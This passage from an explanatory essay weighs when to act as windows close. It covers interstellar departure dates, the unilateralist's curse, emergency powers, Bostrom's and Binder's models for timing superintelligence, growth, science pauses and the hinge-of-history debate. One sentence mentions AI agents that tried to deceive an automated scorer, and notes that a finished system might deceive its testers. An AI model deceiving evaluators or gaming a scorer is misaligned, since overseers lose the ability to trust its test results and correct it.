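| Now | 12,000 years | 12,000 years from now |
| In 300 years | 1,470 years | 1,770 years from now |
| In 633 years | 143 years | 776 years from now |
| In 900 years | 22 years | 922 years from now |

Kennedy also says, in a closing paragraph quoted by Centauri Dreams, that it would be wrong to delay beyond the best date in the hope of a breakthrough. René Heller reached a related result in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017), which accounts for the speed-of-light limit. Above a certain speed, travellers no longer need to fear that later technology will overtake them, as Centauri Dreams reports in *The Incentive Trap* (2017). A journey to Mars already takes less than a year, so faster ships alone would be a poor reason to postpone it.

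The calculation depends on growth continuing for more than six centuries. Kennedy thinks it quite probable that civilisation has already passed the danger of collapse, but many existential risk researchers would disagree. The chance of going 635 years without an event that closes the window is 53% if the annual risk of one is 0.1%, and 0.2% if the annual risk is 1%.

Leaving early is also dangerous, because the travellers would have to keep a ship working for thousands of years. If each year is as dangerous aboard the ship as on Earth, the safest departure date is still the one that gives the shortest total time. If Earth is twice as dangerous as the ship, the formula makes the best date only about 100 years earlier. With ships this slow, even a considerable danger on Earth would not justify leaving now.

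### The unilateralist's curse

These calculations assume that one person or group decides whether to act. Often several governments, companies or donors could each act alone, and then the one most convinced that time is running out decides for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much action even if all of them want what is best for the world.

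Suppose that some drastic step would be a mistake, and that each of five actors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 ≈ 41%.

If twenty actors each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one of them does so is 88%. A similar problem arises in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner may therefore have paid too much.

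The physicist Joseph Rotblat believed he faced a closing window. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British bomb project, though historians usually give more weight to a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls wrote in 1940. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. It is hard to say whether his decision to confide in colleagues did harm, but he based it on an underestimate of the time available.

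Arguments about closing windows are especially vulnerable to such mistakes. Estimates of the danger vary enormously, so among many actors, somebody's estimate will probably be high enough to justify acting at once. Someone who thinks time is short also has a reason to skip the consultation that might reveal the error.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity": people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They suggest several ways to do so:

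- The actors can share their evidence before deciding, although this takes time and some information is dangerous to spread.
- Each can ask what to believe if everyone else able to act has decided against it. Somebody who is the only one in favour has probably overestimated the benefits.
- They can hold a vote or follow existing laws. If a majority of the five actors had to agree, the chance of taking the mistaken step would fall from 41% to 0.9%.

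American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at Asilomar in February 1975.

The figures of 41% and 0.9% hold only if the actors make mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same forecast, and it is wrong 10% of the time, they will all be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote won't help.

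The curse can also prevent good projects. If a project needs the consent of five governments, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Requiring every party to ratify an international treaty therefore biases the outcome towards missing the window.

The main objection is that much scientific and political progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle.

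They reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse offset an even stronger bias against acting alone, which has since weakened in science. Their reply is plausible, but it leaves the principle with little historical support. The case for the principle is strongest when a mistake would be irreversible. A donor who funds a prototype alone can stop next year, whereas a country that releases an organism into the wild may be unable to recall it.

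### Emergency powers

A collective decision can also go wrong if people give their government too much power because they fear a window is closing. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, warn that research on existential risk creates "response risk", the risk that measures against a danger will do serious harm. They call governments' tendency to exploit emergencies to strengthen their authority the "Stomp Reflex". A greater supposed danger can justify more extreme measures, and the threat of human extinction could justify almost any measure.

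Cremer and Kemp take their examples mostly from national security. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions supported a large expansion of surveillance. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the disaster's size and severity.

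Cremer and Kemp are particularly critical of Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention might by default devastate civilisation. Bostrom discusses preventing this with worldwide surveillance, including cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear, and says that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did. Cremer and Kemp fear that aspiring autocrats could use such proposals. They also see little evidence that mass surveillance works, and note that the states and large companies that control it create many of the dangers.

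Defenders of research on existential risk reply that anyone who applies Ord's definition of existential catastrophe consistently must count the danger of permanent emergency rule against acting now. They add that Bostrom's proposal applies only if a technology is so destructive that ordinary policing would fail. And some threats do require fast action, such as an outbreak in which cases double every few days.

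These replies answer the charge that the reasoning itself favours tyranny, but they are less effective against the concern about misuse. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people who hold these views don't want to justify atrocities, but they worry that others could use the argument. An official seeking emergency powers is unlikely to give full weight to the danger of keeping them.

The historical evidence is suggestive but limited. Governments may declare more emergency measures when their other institutions are weak, and those weak institutions, rather than the measures, could cause the extra deaths. The Patriot Act and nuclear secrecy are selected examples, so they cannot show how often emergency powers do more harm than good.

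Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies and the wider public to judge proposals to reduce risk. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes, and that voters who would bear the consequences are unlikely to accept extreme sacrifices for speculative gains. They also dispute that dangerous technologies are unstoppable, citing a 1976 treaty against hostile modification of the environment, which seems to have curtailed research on using weather as a weapon. An assembly can still be wrong, and it cannot include people who have not been born. Deliberation also takes time, but six months would seldom matter for a project that needs decades.

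Another of their objections concerns enormous stakes. Bostrom has argued that if there is a 1% chance of 10^54 future people, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Such reasoning can make almost any expense look justified, but it does not by itself justify haste. In the break-even model, the value of success multiplies both the chance of success from starting now and the chance from waiting, so it cancels out. If a project turned out to be a trillion times more valuable than anyone had thought, that would be a reason to spend more on it, but it would not change the best time to start.

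## When acting sooner is itself dangerous

The break-even model left out the benefit of finishing a project sooner. For space settlement, that benefit could be enormous. Bostrom has tried to estimate it and concluded that it still matters far less than the danger of never settling space. If he is right, haste that adds even slightly to existential risk does more harm than good.

### The cost of each second of delay

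In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) observes that stars are shining on empty space and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support worthwhile lives. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10^13 stars. Suppose that computers built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The supercluster could then support

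10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

minds at a time. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs 10^38 lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. He also gives a more cautious estimate for people who doubt that a computer could house a mind. With ten billion biological humans around each star, a second of delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

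These numbers seem to make faster technology more valuable than almost anything else. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years and our decisions could hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. If the usable future lasts *L* years, a delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*L* of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by Δ gains about a fraction Δ of it. The two are equal when

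*D* = Δ*L*.

For a future of one billion years and a gain of one percentage point, *D* is 10 million years. Since the future might last several billion years, Bostrom says that one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The formula assumes that success is already likely. If the chance of success were only 50%, the same gain in the one-billion-year example would be worth a delay of about 20 million years.

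The argument also assumes that value adds up across people, so that twice as many good lives are twice as good, and that a life in the distant future counts as much as one today. If we discounted the future by 1% a year, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year. If existential risk instead stayed at 0.1% a year forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years, and the same reduction would justify a delay of about ten years. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years therefore holds only if existential risk eventually falls almost to zero, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts.

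The Effective Altruism Forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies Bostrom's essay as the intellectual foundation for the view that AI needs different treatment from housing or medicine because it could cause extinction. But Bostrom's argument supports delay only when delay makes success more likely, and waiting has its own dangers.

### State risk and transition risk

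Suppose a village lies below a crumbling dam that might burst in any year. Engineers could end the danger by draining the reservoir, but the work itself might break the dam. The yearly danger is a state risk, which builds up for as long as the villagers stay vulnerable. The danger from draining is a transition risk, which they face once, to escape the state risk. The engineers can make draining safer by studying the dam for longer, but the dam might burst while they study it.

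Humanity could face the same choice with a technology for cooling the planet, which might end the danger from climate change but could cause a disaster if engineers got it wrong. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might protect us from pandemics and wars if it worked as intended. In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of when to deploy such a technology.

Let *λ* be the background hazard rate, which the technology would reduce to zero if it worked. Let *r* be the chance that deploying it causes an existential catastrophe, and suppose that safety research makes *r* shrink at a rate *γ* a year. If people deploy the technology after *t* years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the deployment is

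e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *r*).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at a relative rate of *λ*. It raises the second at a relative rate of *γr*/(1 − *r*). People should wait while the second rate is higher and deploy when the two are equal, which happens when

*r* = *λ*/(*λ* + *γ*).

This is the greatest risk worth accepting. The last column of the table shows how long people should wait for the risk to fall to that level if deploying today would carry a 20% risk.

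| Background hazard per year | Yearly fall in deployment risk | Acceptable risk | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 8 years |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | None |

If the background hazard never falls below some minimum, people should eventually deploy the technology however dangerous it is, because otherwise they will certainly die out.

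The forecasts in the first section give a rough *λ* for superintelligence. Subtracting AI's share from the 2022 tournament's extinction figures gives about 0.008% a year using the superforecasters' medians and 0.04% using the experts'. Ord's figures give about 0.07% a year for existential catastrophes from everything except AI. If safety research reduces the risk of deployment by 10% a year, the acceptable risks are 0.08%, 0.4% and 0.7% respectively. The same forecasters put the risk from AI at 0.38%, 3% and 10%. The comparison is loose because their estimates cover many decades rather than a single launch, but it suggests that humanity would benefit from waiting if it could choose the date.

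A single government that fears a 1% annual chance of destruction in a nuclear war would accept a risk of up to 9% from deployment, even though 1% might be the most that humanity as a whole should accept. Binder points out that a new safety technique could do harm in this situation. If the technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government might deploy the system at once, even though a few more years of negotiation could have persuaded it to wait.

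### Counting only the people alive today

An individual's risk of dying is much higher than humanity's risk of extinction, because everyone dies eventually. In 2003 Bostrom noted that someone who cared only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people would die before new technology could benefit them. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes this calculation for AI. He notes that 170,000 people die every day and expects that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of their illness.

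Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year, and people could expect to live for another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below 97%. The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives.

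That calculation compares launching now with never launching. To find the best date, Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk while people continue to die at a rate of *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. After a successful launch the rate drops to *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the risk shrinks at a rate *γ*, his formula implies that people should launch once it has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *γ*).

This is almost the same as Binder's rule, with ordinary mortality as the background hazard. At 10% progress a year, the acceptable risk is about 19%, compared with 1% in Binder's model, where the background hazard was 0.1%. Most of the difference comes from whose survival each model counts, and very little from disagreement about AI.

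The next table shows the best delay when safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
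| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because most of the hoped-for 1,400 years are far in the future, while the danger of dying in a failed launch is near. A better life after launch shortens the delay because people miss more by waiting. The last row assumes people are risk-averse, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Even with that caution, people who start from a risk of 50% would launch when it had fallen to about 21%.

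Slower safety research makes the best delay longer, unless it is so slow that waiting isn't worthwhile. In the simplest version of the model, with an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 1.7 years if the risk falls by 90% a year and 9.4 years if it falls by 10%. If it falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch the system immediately, because people would die faster than it became safer.

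### Why Bostrom favours a late pause

Safety research may not progress steadily. Researchers today can study only the forerunners of superintelligence. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress at that point, then slower progress after researchers have solved the easier problems.

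In one of his scenarios, superintelligence becomes possible in five years, and until then the risk of launching it falls by 5% a year. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan is to wait 1.3 years after the system is ready, until the period of fast progress is over. The wait reduces the risk from about 39% to 20%.

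If developers could also shorten the first five years, their best strategy in Bostrom's model would be to build the system as quickly as possible and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would accept a risk of about 26% to launch five years earlier.

This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, whose rates Bostrom chose for illustration. If a finished system could deceive the people testing it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive an automated scorer, the months after its completion might be less productive than he assumes. They might also be more dangerous, since other companies or thieves could obtain the system. Bostrom allows for a more dangerous world at that stage, but in his model the added danger shortens the best pause because people are more likely to die while they wait.

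He also considers tests that a system can pass or fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly, rather than to set a date in advance. In a five-year scenario with somewhat faster early progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. The benefit is a form of option value, and it disappears if developers intend to launch regardless of the results.

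An actual pause could also go wrong. A pause that came too early might discredit later calls for one, and one that exempted national security might move the research into military programmes. If chips kept improving during a long ban, progress afterwards might be more abrupt than without one. Bostrom finds the idea of a leading company using up its lead on safety work relatively attractive, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the present leads are only a few months.

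### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. The paper sets aside people not yet born and what he calls "arcane" questions, such as whether we live in a simulation. In a note at the top of the online version, he says he had also planned to analyse the best date for minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done".

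This omission matters most, because the argument of *Astronomical Waste* could reverse the result. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He argues that it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others draw from the paper, but that Bostrom still chose to publish this half of the analysis first. Häggström fears that politicians and AI executives will use the paper to justify going faster.

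Critics on the forums where Bostrom posted the paper similarly complained that he often states his conclusions without repeating the condition that only existing people count, for instance when he calls surgery the appropriate comparison. He replied that the title mentions existing people, and that he would not endorse this moral view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the 97% as his estimate of the risk that society should accept.

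Even people alive now care about more than their own lifespans. They may want their children to have good lives, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom agrees, but argues that concern for relatives could roughly cancel out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents. He concedes that the wish for the world not to end belongs to the analysis he left out.

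One reader tested how much that wish could matter by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, where an initial risk of 50% falls by 10% a year, this fairly small concern for the future moves the latest acceptable launch from 9.4 years to almost 20. The risk at launch drops by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

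The strength of that concern is uncertain. Häggström expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Bostrom replied to his critics that governments spend much more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. But someone can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most people did not at first regard extinction as uniquely bad, but more did after being prompted to think about the long-term future.

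The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but launching superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk together. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent. Bostrom answered a related objection by saying that an analysis of the consequences can inform the decision, whoever has the right to make it. He also expects the actual process to fall short of full legitimacy.

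Other objections concern the outcomes that the model compares:

- It averages years of life across the population, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 97% of people. By this standard, killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would be a slight improvement. Few people would accept that.
- It treats death as the worst result. Some critics fear that a small group could control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude.
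- Medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does consider this, and finds that effective treatments for ageing could make it best to wait for decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He told critics that progress on them had so far been slow.

If better medicine halved the death rate to 1.25% a year, the acceptable risk in the simplest version would fall from 19% to about 10%, and the best delay when the initial risk is 50% would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years. People who want to live longer could therefore reduce their need to take risks with AI by funding research on ageing.

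### Growing through a dangerous period

Binder and Bostrom consider the deployment of a single technology. A society can also choose how fast to grow, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) argues that faster growth may make the society safer. As Bostrom summarises the argument, humanity is advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth could shorten the time it spends in this position.

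The mechanism comes from earlier work by the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones on health spending. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, but another year to enjoy what they have remains valuable. They therefore spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Aschenbrenner expects whole societies to likewise spend a growing share of their income on reducing existential risk as they get richer.

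Suppose a society growing at its present rate would take a century to get through a period of danger, with a hazard rate of 1% a year. Its chance of survival would be 37%. If it grew twice as fast, it would get through in 50 years.

| How faster growth affects the hazard | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Present growth, for 100 years | 1% | 37% |
| Double growth, with the same hazard | 1% | 61% |
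| Double growth, with a somewhat higher hazard | 1.5% | 47% |
| Double growth, with twice the hazard | 2% | 36% |
| Double growth, with three times the hazard | 3% | 22% |

In the third row, growth makes each year more dangerous but still improves the overall chance of survival, which is the case Aschenbrenner has in mind. This is most plausible for state risks, such as the danger that existing nuclear arsenals will be used, because less time in the dangerous condition means less exposure. If the danger comes from each new invention, a society that invents twice as fast faces the same total danger in half the time. Inventing faster doesn't make it safer, and makes it less safe if people need time to learn how to handle each invention.

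The argument also works only if governments spend their new wealth on safety. The health spending that inspired it mainly benefits those who pay for it, whereas a country that prevents a global catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Ord was disappointed with British and American spending after Covid, which suggests that wealth and a recent disaster may not be enough to make governments spend on safety.

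Jones later studied how long a society should use AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If AI would also reduce deaths from other causes, a much higher total risk became acceptable, for the same reason as in Bostrom's model.

### Pausing science for a year

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy examined the opposite policy by asking whether the world would be better off if science stopped for a year. A pause would leave people poorer and less healthy than they would otherwise be, but it would also delay discoveries that might let somebody engineer a pandemic. He estimated the benefits of science from historical trends and the dangers from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

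A much simpler calculation, with invented figures for the benefits, makes the structure easier to see. Suppose that a year of science makes life 0.1% better for the next 40 years, so that each person gains the equivalent of 0.04 years of life. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.01% a year. If such a pandemic killed exactly a tenth and each victim lost 40 years, avoiding one year of the danger would save an average of 0.0004 years per person, a hundredth of the benefit from a year of science.

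Extinction changes the comparison because it would also prevent later generations from living. Suppose a pause does those generations no lasting harm, since they make the same discoveries a year later. If the risk of extinction by disease is 0.013% a year, as the tournament experts' estimate implies, a pause would be worthwhile for anyone who cared equally about all of the next 300 years or more. Under the superforecasters' lower estimate, a person would have to care equally about all of the next 26,000 years for a pause to be worthwhile.

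Clancy's full model has the same pattern. The expected returns to science are strongly positive if he sets aside the possibility that new biological capabilities end civilisation. If he includes it, whether the returns are positive depends on which forecasters are right and how much weight the distant future deserves. Those forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction by disease differed by a factor of more than 80, so his model cannot settle the question by itself.

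A pause in all research is also too broad. If some people could already engineer a pandemic, a pause would leave that danger in place and delay vaccines, better air filters and methods of detecting new diseases. Governments can instead slow the few kinds of research that create most of the danger, such as work on mirror bacteria, and speed up work on defences. In Binder's terms, this lowers the transition risk without prolonging the state risk.

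## Whether the present is an unusually decisive time

Bostrom would accept a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point because he expects a vast and fairly safe future afterwards. If people alive now can decide whether humanity reaches that future, their window of opportunity is larger than any in the earlier examples. China lost one project when the Ming voyages ended, whereas humanity would lose everything it might ever have undertaken if this window closed.

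### From the hinge of history to the precipice

The British philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". He wrote that people would soon have much greater power to change their surroundings and themselves, and that if they used it wisely for a few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at Oxford, he said that if there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the universe's history, since only humans could start a galactic civilisation and they could destroy themselves first. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these remarks and notes that Parfit asserts the claim in his books without arguing for it.

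In 1994, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets on which a species discovers science, soon gains the power to destroy itself, and either learns restraint or perishes. He called this stage the time of perils, and Ord calls it the precipice. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that Ord mainly stresses the contrast with the past: since the invention of nuclear weapons, humanity has faced more danger from its own actions than from nature.

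MacAskill describes another route to the same conclusion, which he calls value lock-in. Some technology, most likely superintelligent AI, might let whoever controls it impose their values on the rest of history. The decisive period could then last only a few years, rather than the centuries Parfit had in mind. This matters for the argument about closing windows because there is no reason to hurry this decade if the window stays open for three centuries.

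### How much good a unit of resources can do

MacAskill wanted a version of the hinge claim that could guide a donor. He measures the influence of a time by how much good people could expect to do then by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing it. On his version, we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

Influence in this sense requires knowledge as well as opportunity. A hunter-gatherer whose choice shaped all later history, but who could not have known it, would not count as influential. Later people may know more than we do, so they may be more influential even if their opportunities are worse. If a donor has a 60% chance of choosing the right project and a successor will have an 80% chance, the donor should pass the money on as long as less than a quarter of it will be lost before the successor can use it.

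### The argument from base rates

If humanity settled a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people might still be to come. MacAskill thinks that before looking at any evidence, we should reason as if we were a random sample of all these people. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18.

Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior probability of the hinge claim, that the present is an unusually decisive time, is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, the evidence would have to be about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, the equivalent ratio is about three. The arguments for the hinge claim are informal and concern events that have not happened, so MacAskill thinks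 it more likely that our reasoning is mistaken than that the claim is true. Similarly, someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it.

People have wrongly believed before that they were living at an unusually decisive time. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who advised the ruler of Qin in ancient China to conquer his rivals at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty lasted only about 15 years.

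Mogensen replies that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity will survive and spread to the stars. If we knew this would happen, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because there would be no extinction to prevent. Parfit's point was that humanity might not survive.

Allowing for that possibility changes the calculation. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, including those alive now, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is then the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, written E(1/*N*). This can be far larger than 1/E(*N*), the figure we get by first averaging the population. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That possibility alone contributes

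0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1/77,000,

which is at least 13 orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's figure.

One in 77,000 is still small, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim by a factor of about 8,600. But a whole generation has much better odds than any million of its members. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will come after us, there is at least a 10% chance that no later generation will be more influential than ours. The base-rate argument is therefore a good reason for individuals to doubt that they are special, but a weak reason to think this century doesn't matter much.

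### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's other argument is based on the growth of knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium, and accepted slavery and torture. Money that such a person spent on improving the distant future would probably have done little good, and we could have used it better. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of donors in 1920 and 1970. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers began serious work on the ethics of future populations after Parfit's 1984 book. If knowledge keeps growing, our successors will use money better than we can.

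Mogensen finds it surprising that influence would increase over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill can say that it increases only because he leaves out investment, and it is unclear what he means by that. Spending time recruiting more altruists counts, but founding a religion that shapes values for centuries apparently doesn't. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, it would include all work on existential risk, leaving nothing to compare that work with.

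He also thinks MacAskill makes the wrong comparison. A donor must choose between spending and investing today, so what matters is the difference in how much good they do. Suppose the good done by direct spending and the good done by investing both double each century. A historian who looked only at spending would see its value rising and advise donors to wait, although waiting would gain them nothing.

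These objections still allow the narrower claim that people have a reason to wait for better knowledge if it would change what they do and waiting would not do too much harm. This is the option value from the earlier examples, applied to all of philanthropy, and it is zero if people cannot postpone the decision.

### How AI changed MacAskill's view

MacAskill accepted that the present is unusual, even in his sceptical paper. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a small group can influence a large share of it. Economic growth is also exceptionally fast. After 10,000 years of 2% annual growth, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth must slow long before then. People are likely to discover whatever technology decides their future during a period of rapid invention. But these arguments at best single out the next few thousand years,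 which is too long a period to help a donor decide whether to act this decade.

By the time of a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, MacAskill had largely changed his mind. He took seriously the possibility that human-level AI would arrive within three to five years and that very rapid technological progress would follow. His earlier scepticism had relied on the "outside view", the expectation that broad trends will continue and that the present is ordinary. He had since compared it informally with the "inside view", which means reasoning from the particular causes at work, and thought the inside view had led to better predictions about Covid, vaccines, solar power and AI.

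He also argued that the next five to ten years might be special because investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If progress depends on investment, an unusually large part of that progress should happen during this period.

*Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would follow if AI produced a century of technological progress in a few years. Societies would have to decide in rapid succession how to handle new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and claims to resources in space, and many of those decisions would be hard to reverse. Parliaments and courts would not speed up to match. In an interview, MacAskill illustrated this by squeezing the events of the past century into ten years, which would leave about three months between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of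 Hiroshima.

His change of mind is informative because it went against his published position, but the comparison behind it was informal, and he chose the examples himself. He acknowledged that superforecasters did not share his new view. They had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, which gives him some support. Still, a correct forecast of fast progress is not evidence that today's decisions will shape the next million years. That claim depends on lock-in or extinction, and no one has a track record of predicting either.

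### What a constant risk does to the value of the future

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows that making this century safer is often no more valuable if the century is more dangerous. He extends a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing has value after extinction.

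Humanity survives *i* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

*v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth 4*v*, or four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose that some action reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Survivors gain this century, worth *v*, and the future after it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these are worth *v*/*r*, so the action gains

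*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk gains half a century's worth of value, or 0.5*v*, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon anyway, and the two effects cancel exactly. Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points gains 0.5*v* at a risk of 0.2%, but only 0.005*v* at 20%.

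Later centuries might be more valuable than this one because more people will live in them or because lives will be better. The table shows the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth if the value of each century stays constant, grows in proportion to the number of centuries, or grows with the square of that number.

| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
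|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Growing in proportion | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Growing with the square | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |

If the value of each century grows over time, reducing existential risk can be enormously valuable, but only if the risk is low. If every century instead has the same value *v*, and the risk is a constant 20% per century, reducing that risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of *v*.

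In Thorstad's simple model, reducing this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, which is still a great deal. Reducing the risk from 20% to 18% would save, on average, 160 million of the eight billion people now alive, which would justify a large expense without considering the distant future. Thorstad disputes the claim that almost any reduction, however tiny, matters more than work on poverty or disease. In his model, reducing this century's risk by a trillionth of its present level is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

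### Why the time of perils matters

Survival is worth much more if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is *r* for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level, after which the future is worth *V*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* now gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1)*V*.

The first part is always less than *v*. The second part, which can be huge, is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by the value of that period. The next table shows Thorstad's results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth from a starting level of 20%.

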